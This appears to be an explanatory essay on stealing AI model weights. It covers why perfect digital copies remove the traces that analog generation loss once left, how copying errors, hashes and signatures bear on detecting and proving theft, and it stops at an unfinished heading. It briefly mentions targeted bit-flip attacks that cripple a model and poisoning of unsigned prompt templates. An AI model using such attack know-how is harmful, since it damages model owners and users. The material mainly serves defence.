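# Copying fidelity and model weight theft: what perfect digital copies make easier to detect and harder to bound

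## Analog copying, digital copying and model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who can read the files that store them can copy them exactly. A stolen copy therefore works as well as the owner's, and so does any copy made from it. By contrast, each copy of an analog tape was a little worse than its source, and after enough rounds of copying the result was too poor to be worth having. This loss of quality with each copy, called generation loss, accidentally gave the owners of recordings some protection. Its absence in digital copies affects how well a model's owner can tell whether a theft is under way, whether a model that turns up elsewhere is a stolen copy, how much data has been taken, and how many copies exist.

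### Weights, files and theft

A language model turns input text into numbers, multiplies them by a great many fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers to produce a score for each possible next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the scores fit the training text. Most of what the model can do depends on their final values. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". The program that runs the calculation is short by comparison, and for many models it is public.

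A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits (0s and 1s), commonly 16. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 different patterns, and nearly every pattern stands for one permitted value. One bit gives the sign, several set the scale, and the rest give the leading digits. The computer rounds each value produced by training to a nearby permitted one. The result is a very long sequence of 16-bit numbers, which developers usually split across many large files for convenience.

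The running example is a model with one trillion weights stored at 16 bits each. Its weights take up 10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). A pocket-sized portable drive can hold that much.

Model weights are unusual among a company's secrets because they form a discrete digital object that the company can keep on secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. With weights, both the owner and a thief know exactly what has to be guarded or taken. The two kinds of secret overlap, since access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

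Exfiltration means moving weights out of their owner's control without permission. The term already appears in American state law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the California statute SB 53, the "critical safety incidents" that the statute covers include unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. A theft would not meet that part of the definition until it had killed or injured someone, which could be long after the copying.

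"Theft" is a slightly misleading word for exfiltrating model weights, because it can leave the owner's files unchanged and the model still serving customers. Unlike with a stolen painting, nothing is missing, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

A bit-identical copy matches the original in all 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A usable copy performs nearly as well as the original, whether or not the bits match, and may be much smaller. A thief needs only a usable copy, but the difference can matter a great deal to an owner trying to prove theft.

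### How analog copies lose quality

An analog copying machine measures a physical quantity, such as the magnetisation along a tape, and reproduces it closely but never exactly. Noise is the small random difference between the copy and the source, such as hiss on a tape or grain in a photograph.

Suppose the original signal s has average power S, and each act of copying adds noise of average power N. The first copy is s + e₁, where e₁ is the noise from the first round. The machine makes the second copy from the first, so it reproduces e₁ along with the signal and adds some noise of its own, giving s + e₁ + e₂. After n rounds the copy is

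s + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The power of the accumulated noise is the average of its square. Squaring the sum produces the terms e₁², e₂² and so on, and also cross terms such as 2·e₁·e₂. If the noise in each round is independent of the noise in every other round and averages to zero, the cross terms average to zero as well. That leaves n equal contributions, a total of n·N, and so

signal-to-noise ratio after n copies = S / (n·N) = (ratio of the first copy) / n

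Engineers usually state such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so dividing a ratio by n subtracts 10·log₁₀(n) dB. The second copy is 3 dB worse than the first, the tenth 10 dB worse, and the hundredth 20 dB worse.

If anything, the formula underestimates how much analog copies degrade, because it assumes that errors are uncorrelated from one copy to the next. A lens that darkens the corners of a picture darkens them again in every copy, and identical errors add up in amplitude. Their power therefore grows as n², so after ten copies it has risen by 20 dB instead of 10.

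Telephone engineers knew this problem well because every amplifier on a long line copies the signal that reaches it. Oliver, Pierce and Shannon, three engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained it in "The Philosophy of PCM" (*Proceedings of the I.R.E.*, 1948). If a line of 100 links must be as clear as a single link, each link may add only one-hundredth of the noise. They wrote that conventional transmission of high-quality speech needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 to 70-odd dB.

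If the floor is 60 dB and a machine's first copy has a signal-to-noise ratio of 70 dB, the tenth copy in the chain is at the floor and the eleventh is below it. With a ratio of 80 dB on the first copy, the chain reaches the floor at the hundredth copy.

### Regeneration

PCM is pulse code modulation, a way of sending speech as pulses that are either on or off. The transmitter measures the height of the sound wave at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, and sends the number of that level in binary. Seven on-off pulses are enough for 128 levels. At intervals along the line stands a repeater, and what it does differs from what an amplifier does:

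1. It samples the incoming voltage at the moment when a pulse is due.
2. It compares that voltage with a threshold halfway between "off" and "on".
3. It treats anything over the threshold as a 1 and anything under it as a 0.
4. It sends out a brand-new pulse of standard height, or no pulse, at the standard time.

Regeneration removes small disturbances at every repeater. Suppose "off" is 0 volts, "on" is 5 volts and the threshold is 2.5. A 1 leaves the transmitter at 5.0 volts and reaches the first repeater at 4.4, and the repeater sends out 5.0. The next stretch of cable adds 0.3, so the second repeater receives 5.3 and also sends out 5.0. Two amplifiers in their place would have passed on 4.4 and then 4.7. The height of each regenerated pulse depends only on which side of the threshold the old one fell. Meacham and Peterson (1948), in *An Experimental Multichannel Pulse Code Modulation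 System of Toll Quality*, described the received pulses as literally "as good as new". They added that signals without standard values cannot be regenerated, since a repeater has no standard value to restore them to.

Noise still does harm when it is large enough to carry a pulse across the threshold. The repeater then sends out a perfectly formed wrong symbol, and every later repeater copies it. How often this happens depends very steeply on the signal-to-noise ratio. Oliver, Pierce and Shannon calculated the following figures for a line that carries 100,000 pulses a second:

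| Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of misreading a pulse | One error about every |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 dB | 10⁻² | thousandth of a second |
| 17.4 dB | 10⁻⁴ | tenth of a second |
| 19.6 dB | 10⁻⁶ | 10 seconds |
| 21.0 dB | 10⁻⁸ | 20 minutes |
| 22.0 dB | 10⁻¹⁰ | day |
| 23.0 dB | 10⁻¹² | 3 months |

If each copy is made from the one before and flips any given bit with probability p, the chance that the bit is wrong after n copies is (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2. This formula accounts for bits that flip and later flip back. When n·p is small, the result is very nearly n·p. For the 2 TB model and an illustrative p of 10⁻¹², the first copy would have about 16 wrong bits out of 16 trillion, and the hundredth would have about 1,600.

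The number of errors in a regenerated digital chain grows in proportion to the number of links n, as noise power does in an analog chain, but a much smaller improvement in each link makes up for it. An analog line of 100 links needs a hundredfold cut in the noise of every link, which is 20 dB. A PCM line of 100 links needs a hundredfold cut in the error rate, say from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹². According to the table, that takes one decibel, or about a quarter more signal power. Oliver, Pierce and Shannon therefore concluded that the demands on each link are "almost independent of the total length of the system".

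The drawback of digital transmission is that errors rise sharply as the signal-to-noise ratio falls. In the same table, a drop from 19.6 dB to 13.3 dB raises the error rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, enough to put a wrong bit in about one 16-bit number in seven. The same drop would make an analog signal only somewhat noisier.

Digital encoding also loses some detail, because it rounds each measurement to a permitted level, and no repeater can restore what was lost. In PCM this loss occurs once, at the transmitter, and the engineer chooses its size: each extra binary pulse per measurement improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 6 dB, and ten pulses give roughly 70 dB. Model weights are also rounded before they are stored in a file, but the owner's model runs on those rounded numbers, so a thief who copies the file gets the model the owner uses, with no further loss.

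Something like regeneration goes on all the time inside a computer. The Open University's course material *Interpreted automatic formal systems* says that a computer must read and write 1s and 0s with complete success and nothing in between. Lavagnino's *Digital and Analog Texts* notes that present-day machines use high and low voltages, rather than the switches of the popular picture that are simply on or off, and that their circuits at many points push signals towards the two extremes and away from the ambiguous middle.

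Copying software can remove even the few errors that n·p predicts. It does so with a hash, a short number computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Divide the 2 TB into two million pieces of one megabyte and record the hash of each. With p at 10⁻¹², about 16 pieces will arrive with a wrong bit. Their hashes will not match, and the software fetches those 16 again. The chance that any of them fails a second time is around one in 8,000, and a third attempt would deal with that. Once every copy in the chain has gone through such a check against the original hashes, n drops out of the calculation, and the thousandth copy is as likely to be perfect as the first. (Generation loss does come back if somebody re-encodes the data in a way that discards detail, as people do whenever they save a compressed photograph again and again.)

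### What makes a system digital

Regeneration works on pulses, letters and poker chips but fails on paintings. In *Analog and Analog* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland asks what the first group has in common. He begins with Rembrandt and Shakespeare. No copy of a Rembrandt equals the original, which itself slowly decays, but there are millions of perfect copies of most of Shakespeare's sonnets. A sonnet is a sequence of letters, and a small blot on a letter doesn't change which letter it is.

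His definition of a digital device has four parts:

- a set of types, meaning kinds of symbol, such as the letters of the alphabet;
- procedures for writing and reading tokens, the individual marks that belong to those types;
- a statement of the working conditions;
- the requirement that, under those conditions, writing a token and then reading it back is both "positive" and reliable.

A positive procedure is one that can succeed completely, and a reliable one does so practically every time. Parking a car in a garage is positive if success means getting it inside, but not if success means placing it exactly midway between the walls, because every attempt would leave some error. Haugeland treats analog devices as those whose procedures can only approximate. Better equipment shrinks the margin of error, but each further reduction is harder than the last, and the margin never reaches zero.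 The derivation of generation loss models a machine of this kind.

A gap between the types lets a procedure be positive. Haugeland imagines pencil lines that stand for different symbols according to their length. If every length from 2 to 3 cm is one symbol and every length from 3 to 4 cm is the next, a line very close to 3 cm could be either. If every other half-centimetre is left unused, a reader who can measure to within a quarter of a centimetre can always tell the symbols apart. The unused range between 0 and 5 volts separates the two voltage levels in the same way.

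Another of his examples applies to numbers with many digits. Poker players could bet with coloured chips, where a red chip is worth ten whites and a blue one is worth a hundred, or with spoonfuls of coloured sand at the same values, measured to within 2 per cent. In a bet of 325, the expected error in the three spoonfuls of blue sand would be worth more than all five spoonfuls of white, so the small denominations would be pointless. Small chips keep their full value because players count the blue ones exactly. Similarly, digital copying preserves the least significant bit of a 16-bit weight as reliably as its sign.

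Philosophers still disagree about what "analog" means. Haugeland doubted that a satisfactory general definition was possible. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues that the usual view that analog means continuous is wrong, and points to historical analog computers that worked in discrete steps. Generation loss follows from the approximate copying procedure and the noise that each round passes on, however analog computers are defined.

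A digital copy is perfect when it has the same symbols as the original, even if the two differ physically. Müller (2008), in *Representation in Digital Systems*, observes that one can write the same word twice although one cannot make exactly the same mark twice. Haigh, in *Defining Digitalities I*, argues that digitality lies in how people or machines read an object, as symbols from a finite set, rather than in the object itself. Two drives that hold the same weights differ in countless physical details, which the reading procedure ignores. Haugeland, as quoted by Lavagnino, called "digital" "a mundane engineering notion, root and branch". Perfect copying depends on equipment working within its limits, and equipment sometimes fails.

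### What noise used to do for an owner

Nobody designed generation loss as a security measure, but it did two things for the owner of a recording.

Noise limited the number of useful generations. If the first copy has a signal-to-noise ratio of A decibels and people will accept no less than B, the chain lasts for about 10^((A − B)/10) copies. Whoever held the master could always make a better copy than anyone else, and a pirate several generations down the chain could add few more usable generations. However, someone with a good tape could still make as many direct copies of it as time allowed. Suppose each tape is copied k times and noise limits the chain to G generations. The total is then k + k² + … + k^G copies, which for k = 10 and G = 3 is 1,110. With bit-identical copies there is no limit G, because any copy can serve as a master.

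Noise also left evidence of how a tape had been copied. If an owner knew that first copies had a signal-to-noise ratio of 70 dB and found a copy at 63 dB, they could infer about five generations of copying, since a 7 dB drop means about five times as much noise. Particular flaws were more informative than the average noise level. A burst of hiss on one tape reappeared on every tape dubbed from it, so two tapes with the same burst probably had a common ancestor. Scholars use the same reasoning to draw family trees of manuscripts from shared copying errors. A bit-identical copy of a set of weights carries no such evidence, because the third-generation copy and the three-hundredth are the same string of bits.

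A disk can retain traces of data that has been overwritten. Lavagnino quotes Peter Gutmann's account of 1990s magnetic disks, in which a 1 written over a 0 leaves a signal nearer 0.95 and a 1 written over another 1 leaves a signal nearer 1.05. Ordinary circuits read both as 1, but Gutmann held that special equipment could tell them apart and recover the earlier data. An investigator who seizes the disk may learn something from these traces, but copying the file to another drive does not copy them, because that drive writes its own 1s and 0s.

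Owners lost only a weak defence when copying became digital. Noise in analog copying never prevented the first copy, which was often good enough. It would have protected weights even less, because models still work when their numbers are rounded a fair amount. A thief with an analog recording of the weights might have made copies of copies for many generations before the model became useless.

### Four questions about a stolen copy

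Owners and governments tend to ask whether they would "know" about a theft of weights. That runs together several things that call for different evidence. Detecting something means getting a sign that it has happened. Bounding something means being able to state a maximum and defend it, including for events that left no sign. A burglar alarm that stayed silent all night is weak evidence about the night unless somebody also knows that no one could have got in without setting it off. Perfect copying bears on four separate questions:

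1. Can the owner notice a copy as it leaves? The original does not change, so the signs have to come from the act of copying: somebody reads the files, and up to 2 TB of data crosses the edge of the owner's network or goes out of the door on a drive.

2. Can the owner recognise a copy found later? The suspect may be a set of files that an investigator can compare bit by bit, or only an online service that answers questions. The owner may also want to know which of several authorised copies it came from.

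3. Can the owner put a ceiling on how much data has left? An answer would take the form "no more than X bits between these two dates". X then has to stand comparison with 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, the size of the full set of weights, and also with the size of the smallest usable copy.

4. Can anyone put a ceiling on how many copies exist? Suppose one copy is outside the owner's control, and in each round every holder makes one more. After ten rounds there are 1,024 copies and after twenty there are more than a million, all as good as the first, and a bit-identical copy contains no record of how many others there are.

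## Errors in storing, loading and moving weights

To run the 2 TB example model on a new server, an engineer reads the files from a disk, sends them over a network, loads them into memory and passes them to accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the multiplication. Bits can flip at every step. The most troublesome flips are silent corruptions, which Kelemen (2007), in *Silent Corruptions*, a talk on storage at physics laboratories, defined as unintended changes to data without any error or warning. The causes he listed include faulty hardware, noisy cables, and bugs in firmware and operating systems.

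### Disks

A drive stores check bits beside each block of data and uses them to correct small errors when it reads the block. If the damage is too great to correct, the drive returns an error message instead of the data. Makers of low-cost hard drives have advertised about one such failure per 10 TB read, or one for every five readings of the 2 TB model. The real rate may be much lower. In a 2005 trial, engineers moved about 2,000 TB through low-cost drives and saw five failures, compared with the 200 predicted by the advertised rate. At either rate, the failures do little harm to a copy, because the copying software receives the error message and can try again or read from another disk.

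Check bits don't reveal the error when faulty firmware fails to write a block at all, because the old block is still there and matches its own check bits. The encyclopedia article *Data corruption* cites a survey of more than 1.5 million hard drives over 41 months, which found over 400,000 silent corruptions, about one for every four drives. More than 30,000 of them also went undetected by the RAID controller, the device that spreads data over several disks so that the data survives the loss of one.

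Engineers at CERN tested the whole path inside a machine by writing known data and reading it back. According to the summary in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), they wrote about 97,000 TB across 3,000 machines in six months and found 128 MB of permanently corrupted data. The corruption came as 500 errors on 100 of the machines, an average of one error per 194 TB. At that rate, about 99 in 100 copies of a 2 TB model would have no errors, and the other would have a damaged patch. If the corruption were spread evenly, every copy would have about 2,600 bad bytes.

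### Networks

To cross a network, the 2 TB is split into about 1.4 billion packets of some 1,460 bytes each. An Ethernet link attaches a 32-bit check to every packet, and the equipment at the other end of the link tests it. Each router then removes the old check and computes a new one. If a router damages a packet in memory, the new check matches the damaged data and doesn't reveal the error. Only the 16-bit checksum of TCP, the protocol that manages most Internet transfers, normally stays with the packet from sender to receiver. This checksum is weak. *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet*, by Shannigrahi and Partridge, notes that it misses reordered pieces of data and inserted runs of 16 zeros.

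*When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) examined two years of Internet traces. Between 1 packet in 1,100 and 1 in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum, although the link checks should already have caught nearly all the damage. Stone and Partridge estimated that between 1 packet in 16 million and 1 in 10 billion is damaged but passes the TCP checksum. In *How Both TCP and Ethernet Checksums Fail*, Evan Jones describes a likely case at Twitter. A faulty switch was corrupting packets, and although the network dropped most of them, at least one apparently passed both the Ethernet and TCP checks. Engineers replaced the switch, but the bad data stayed in a cache until they cleared it some time later.

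The estimates date from 2000, and Shannigrahi and Partridge complain that nobody had done a comparable study in the following 20 years. Encryption has also become routine since then. An encrypted connection checks data far more strictly than TCP does, so a damaged packet normally breaks the connection and never reaches the file. That protection ends when the receiving machine decrypts the data, so it does not catch errors made while writing the data to disk. TACC, a supercomputing centre in Texas, warns its users that copying tools based on SSH, a common encrypted protocol, report success once the transmission completes, without checking that the two files match.

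Some services compare whole files, and their logs give the most direct evidence of transfer errors. Shannigrahi and Partridge cite four years of records from ESnet, the network that connects American national laboratories, in which 1 in 121 transfers delivered a file whose checksum differed from the original's.

### One transfer and a chain of one hundred

These rates give very different estimates for the 2 TB model. In the table, each copy is made from the previous one, and nobody checks a hash.

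| Basis of the estimate | Expected errors in one transfer | Expected errors after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CERN: one error per 194 TB | 0.01 | 1 |
| ESnet: one bad transfer in 121 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| TCP, low estimate: one packet in 10 billion | 0.14 | 14 |
| TCP, high estimate: one packet in 16 million | 86 | 8,600 |

The TCP rows assume unencrypted traffic and the faulty equipment of the 1990s, so they are probably too high for a transfer today. The ESnet row is probably too low, because it treats the 2 TB model as one average transfer, and 2 TB is larger than average. At the CERN and ESnet rates, the hundredth copy in an unchecked chain would have between a one-third and a one-half chance of being bit-identical to the first.

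A hash check removes nearly all of the remaining risk. Shannigrahi and Partridge calculate the odds for a 32-bit check value, which a randomly damaged file matches by chance once in about 4.3 billion tries. If 1 transfer in 121 is damaged, a damaged file passes the check once in 520 billion transfers. Over a chain of 100 checked transfers, the risk of an undetected error is about one in 5 billion. With the 256-bit hashes now in common use, the risk is too small to matter.

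A single check at the end of the chain detects damage just as reliably but does not repair it, so the last holder still needs clean copies of the damaged pieces. Scientists who worry about errors tend to go back to the original publisher for their data, according to Shannigrahi and Partridge. The two propose a signed list of check values, one for each chunk of the file, so that anyone with the list could fetch chunks from any site and test them on arrival.

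The check values have to come from the original file. If a machine damages a file and then computes its hash, the hash matches the damaged file, and every exact copy of that file will pass the check.

### Memory

Memory errors are more frequent on AI hardware than on ordinary servers. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two field studies. ByteDance's fleet of 100,000 servers with conventional DDR4 memory averaged 0.07 errors per memory device per month. Huawei's 15,000 accelerators, which used stacked high-bandwidth memory, averaged 35. The workloads differed, so the 500-fold gap is only a rough guide. Newer generations of stacked memory also correct many errors inside the chip.

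GPU memory typically stores 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data. According to Ko and colleagues, manufacturers often prefer a code that lets the hardware correct any single wrong bit, detect any two, and detect about 99.6 per cent of larger errors. If the hardware detects an error it cannot correct, the job usually stops. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, Meta recorded 72 interruptions from such errors, or one every 18 hours. The example model fits in the memory of about 32 accelerators with 80 GB each. At Meta's rate per accelerator, a server of that size would stop because of such an error about once a year.

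A bit flip in memory changes only the working copy of the weights, and reloading the file from disk repairs it. The flip becomes a copying error if the machine writes the contents of its memory to a new file.

### Processors

Check bits protect stored or moving data, but they help less when a chip miscalculates. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres cause silent corruption because of manufacturing defects. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. On one large platform, testing before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the defective machines.

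Processor faults hardly matter for copying. In Google's tests, a defective processor produced a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours. Sending 2 TB at 10 gigabits a second takes 27 minutes, so if one chip in a thousand is defective, the chance of a processor error in one copy is about one in 2.7 million.

Training is more exposed to these errors because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. At Google's rate, about 16 of 16,384 accelerators would be defective. Mitra and colleagues found that known defective accelerators each made an error about every 45 days while training, so those 16 would make roughly 20 errors in a 54-day run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption in its Llama 3 run, and an estimate from Google of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Those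 counts cover only the errors that somebody noticed. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of training on AMD chips, also lists silent corruption among the failure modes that engineers had to resolve.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each one and on a healthy machine. Healthy machines all produced exactly the same numbers. On the faulty machines, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, looked almost the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy result. The researchers also trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, and most faulty machines produced models that scored about as well as the healthy machine's. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the resulting model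 scored zero on one task.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into small models during training. Errors in the values that determine which words attend to which barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Faults elsewhere often caused bigger jumps in the loss that later training smoothed out. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) could limit the damage from faults by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious.

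The owner's finished file includes the effects of any errors made in training, and a thief's copy reproduces them exactly. If the owner loses the file, training again may not recreate it, because a single faulty chip can make the second run end in different weights. An owner who may need to prove a bit-for-bit match should therefore keep the original file or its hashes.

### What one wrong bit does to a weight

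The effect of a flip depends mostly on which bit it hits. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number f. Leaving aside a few special patterns, the weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

For a weight of 0.5, single flips have these results:

| Flipped bit | New value |
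|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |

A flip in the fraction can't change a weight by more than half its size, and a flip in the sign changes it by exactly twice its size. A flip in the exponent can change it far more. Ko and colleagues number the exponent bits from 0 to 7 and show that changing bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2 to the power 2^p, and changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. The highest exponent bit, which one in 16 random flips hits, is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. That includes nearly all trained weights, so flipping this bit multiplies them by about 3 × 10³⁸.

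Ko and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. They flipped random bits in the weights and in the far more numerous intermediate results. Flips in the sign and fraction had no significant effect until they reached a rate of one bit in 100,000. When the researchers flipped only the highest exponent bit, at an average of 1.5 flips per trial, the model was reduced to nearly random guessing in 10 trials out of 100. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults that occur while a model processes a prompt, and ranks bfloat16 as the most fragile format tested. Whole-number formats did best, since their largest possible value is never far from the normal range.

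Random bit flips can still ruin a model, however. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits at random in a small model with 8-bit weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined it. Actual faults can also be more complex than these tests suggest. In a simulation of faults inside a GPU, described in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most of the resulting bit-flip errors affected more than one bit.

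### A few weights that matter greatly

Some weights are far more important than others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Its average score on standard tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest ones, the average fell by less than one percentage point. They called such critical weights "super weights" and found no more than six in any model they examined. A super weight produces one enormous intermediate value that persists through the later layers. Without the super weight, the model assigns too much probability to words such as "the".

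Later work has narrowed the finding. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed weights chosen for size alone and found no measurable effect. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many sub-networks, and found super weights in just one. He suggests that such designs usually spread influence too widely for any one weight to become indispensable.

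A random bit flip will almost never hit a super weight. If the example model had six among its trillion weights, the chance would be about 6 in a trillion. Accidental flips of the highest exponent bit are a far greater danger, since every weight has one. An attacker, however, can choose which bit to flip, and *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip can push a model's accuracy almost to zero.

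### Accidental errors as tracing marks

Shared hiss can show that two tapes have a common ancestor, and shared bit errors could do the same for copies of weights. Suppose two copies are made independently from an original of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and each has 16 wrong bits in random places. The expected number of shared errors is 16 × 16 / (1.6 × 10¹³), or about one in 60 billion. Even one shared error would therefore be strong evidence that both copies came from a source that already had it, though an investigator would first have to rule out a firmware bug that damages the same place every time. If one copy had all the errors of another and some more, it probably came later in the same line of copies.

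Most copies have no such errors, and a copy without errors could have come from anyone. At the CERN rate, an unchecked copy picks up an error about 1 time in 100, so leaked weights that had been copied five times without checks would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of carrying one. Any recipient who verifies the files against the original hashes and fetches the bad pieces again from a clean source removes all the errors, even without trying to hide anything. Errors that visibly harm the model are also likely to make somebody replace the file, so those that remain are mainly small changes that nobody noticed.

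Accidental errors are also poorly placed for tracing a leak. An error in the master file appears in every authorised copy, so the owner cannot use it to tell which recipient leaked the weights. An error that arises on one recipient's disk could identify that recipient, but only if the owner had a record of it, and an owner who compared the files closely enough to find it would normally repair it. An owner who instead left it in place and recorded who held that copy would be using it as a deliberate mark, and could add such marks without waiting for a disk error.

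## Checking whether two sets of weights are the same

The hashes that let copying software find damaged pieces can also show whether two sets of weights are identical. Each holder can compute a hash, which is a short number, and compare it with the other's without exchanging any files. An owner could help an investigator check a seized drive for stolen weights by sharing only the hash.

### How a hash works

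SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number:

1. The software adds some bits to the end of the file, including a record of its length, so that the file divides evenly into blocks of 512 bits.
2. It sets a 256-bit running value to a fixed starting number, which is the same for every file.
3. It mixes the first block into the running value through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations.
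4. It does the same with each later block. The running value after the last block is the hash.

The 2 TB example model has about 31 billion blocks. If one bit of a copy differs, the running value differs from that block onwards, and the mixing spreads the difference to about half of the 256 bits in the final hash. Comparing hashes therefore doesn't show how much two files differ, since a copy with one flipped bit has a hash as unlike the original's as an unrelated file does.

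Two different files can share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes. For any one pair, the chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Because n files form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the chance of at least one match grows roughly with n². Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, expects to hold more than an exabyte (a million TB) by the end of 2026, according to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An exabyte split into 64 KB pieces would give about 16 trillion pieces and 10²⁶ pairs. The chance that at least one pair of different pieces shared a hash would be about 1 in 10⁵¹.

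Creating two files with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because each new attempt can match any earlier one. *XET* (Denis, 2025), a draft specification of a storage protocol for large files such as models, sets this as the minimum difficulty for an acceptable hash function.

### Hashes for a model with many pieces

A single hash of a large file shows that something differs but not where. A tree of hashes also shows the location. Suppose a file has eight pieces, A to H. The software hashes each piece, then joins the hashes in pairs (A with B, C with D, and so on) and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, depends on every bit of the file.

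Changing piece C changes the hash of C, the hash for C and D, the hash for A to D, and the root, but no other hashes. Someone comparing two trees can start at the roots and follow the mismatches down to C in three steps. The same search takes 25 steps for the example model, which has about 31 million pieces of 64 KB. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of all the pieces take up only 1 GB.

A tree can also prove where a fragment came from. Suppose investigators recover a 64 KB piece of a model whose root the owner recorded earlier. The owner gives them the 25 neighbouring hashes along the path from that piece to the root, and they use the piece and these hashes to recompute the root. If it matches the recorded root, the fragment belongs to the recorded file. The investigators can check this without seeing the rest of the weights.

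Real designs vary. XET joins between two and nine hashes at a time instead of always two. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a list with one hash for each of a model's files, separate hashes for parts of the largest files, and optionally a root hash for the whole list. Many processors can then work on different files at once, and a user who needs only some files can check just those.

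### Signing a model

A hash by itself cannot show whether a file's bytes "were ever the right bytes", as Nesbitt writes in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026). A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot forge a new one.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) issued a standard format for signing models, known as OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a signature file lists every file in the model, including settings as well as weights, with its hash, and that a single signature covers the whole list. To verify a model, the user checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list, and any mismatch makes the check fail.

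Private keys can leak, so the standard also works with Sigstore, an open-source signing system that issues short-lived certificates tied to a login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log records every signing, which makes it hard for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity. Automatic signature checking is less common. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that engineers still have to set up the check manually on the servers that download and run models, although the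 software company Red Hat ships a tool for it.

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the signing identity vouched for exactly these bytes. The proof holds wherever the file came from. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that this is the main reason to sign, because a download site's security does not protect copies that reach users through mirrors, other hosts or offline transfers.

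A signature does not guarantee that a model performs well or fairly, as CoSAI notes. A publisher can sign a statement about test scores or training data, but users still have to trust that it is true. Someone else may also be using the signer's identity. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that gave anyone who stole one login token permanent permission to sign. And a signature covers only the files it lists. In the attacks studied in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the signed weights were intact, but the attacker had altered unsigned templates that shape the model's input. Signing the whole bundle prevented the attack.

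Signing was designed to protect users from fake or altered models, and it does much less for an owner whose real model has been stolen. A stolen copy passes the check just as an authorised one does. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, on the grounds that nobody can falsely attribute a model to a producer who signs everything. But the signature is in a separate file, so someone can omit it and publish the same weights under another name with their own valid signature. The public log may help settle a dispute over such a copy, because its dated entry shows that the owner had signed those bytes by that date.

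### What an exact match proves

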